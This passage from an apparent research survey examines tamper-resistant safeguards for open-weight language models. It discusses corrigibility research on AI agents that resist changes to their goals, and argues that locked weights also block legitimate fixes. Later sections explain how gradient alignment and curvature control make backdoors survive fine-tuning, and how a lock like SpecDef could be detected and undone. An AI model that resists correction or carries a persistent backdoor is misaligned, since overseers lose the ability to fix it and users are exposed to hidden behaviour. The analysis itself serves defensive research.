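Researchers who study corrigibility regard openness to correction as a safety property in itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that does not resist authorized parties' attempts to change its goals and constraints. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) argues that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes, and proposes goals under which it accepts updates through designated channels, so that people can correct errors. Both papers concern agents with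 an incentive to resist, whereas a locked model is hard to change for purely numerical reasons. But the result could be similar for someone trying to fix a mistake.

Training has no equivalent of an authorized party, because the same data and settings produce the same update whoever runs them. Suppose a university finds that a protected model refuses harmless questions about viruses, much as a corrected version of TAR was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. To fix this, it would fine-tune the model on such questions with helpful answers. This data would look much like a tamperer's, so a safeguard that blocks one set could easily block the other.

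Tamirisa and colleagues argue that strong tamper resistance can be compatible with harmless editing, because their biology model could still learn economics. They taught it economics at a learning rate of 0.000002, near the bottom of the range that Rosati and colleagues tested, so the result covers only gentle fine-tuning. Economics is also unrelated to the safeguard, and correcting the safeguard itself is a harder test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether any method can block harmful changes to a model while allowing useful ones.

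Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping an unprotected copy. They can correct that copy, add the protection again and publish a new version. Users of the old version would depend on the developer for corrections, which removes one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model.

Choi's *Secret Coordinates* explores a way to make a model easy to edit only for authorized users. Many different settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same answers, so a developer could use a secret key to choose a setting that is hard to edit. Someone with the key could convert the weights back and edit them easily, while everyone else would find editing harder. Choi proves this difference only for one kind of edit in a simple two-layer model. If the method worked for large language models, it would provide the missing distinction between authorized users and everyone else, but the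 developer would have to decide who gets the key and prevent it from leaking.

### Protection for malicious backdoors

Methods that make safeguards last can also make malicious behaviours last. Attack researchers already use gradient alignment and controlled curvature, two of the properties that defenders hope to use. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that match images with text, derives a limit on how much one step of clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor. If the gradients align and the learning rate is small enough, the step does not reduce attack success. The study also controls curvature to make the backdoor last. Cui and colleagues use the same gradient alignment in language models.

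Attackers may gain more from backdoor persistence techniques than defenders do. Training that makes a behaviour robust to unrelated fine-tuning protects a backdoor well, because an honest user who doesn't know the trigger can often try only unrelated fine-tuning. The same training gives refusals little protection from someone who fine-tunes the model specifically to stop refusing.

Open-weight models are an obvious target because they often pass through several developers before reaching a user. Casper and colleagues warn that any of these developers could add harmful behaviour. Someone who added a backdoor and then locked the weights would prevent the user from removing it with further training, the most common remedy.

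A lock like SpecDef would at least be easier to find than the backdoor it protected. It leaves extra layers and singular values thousands of times their normal size, and a user can look for these without knowing any trigger. The user could then undo the lock with the same methods a tamperer would use, and try to remove the backdoor in the usual way. A backdoor that lasts because of gradient alignment or low curvature leaves no such obvious marks in the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning might not remove it.
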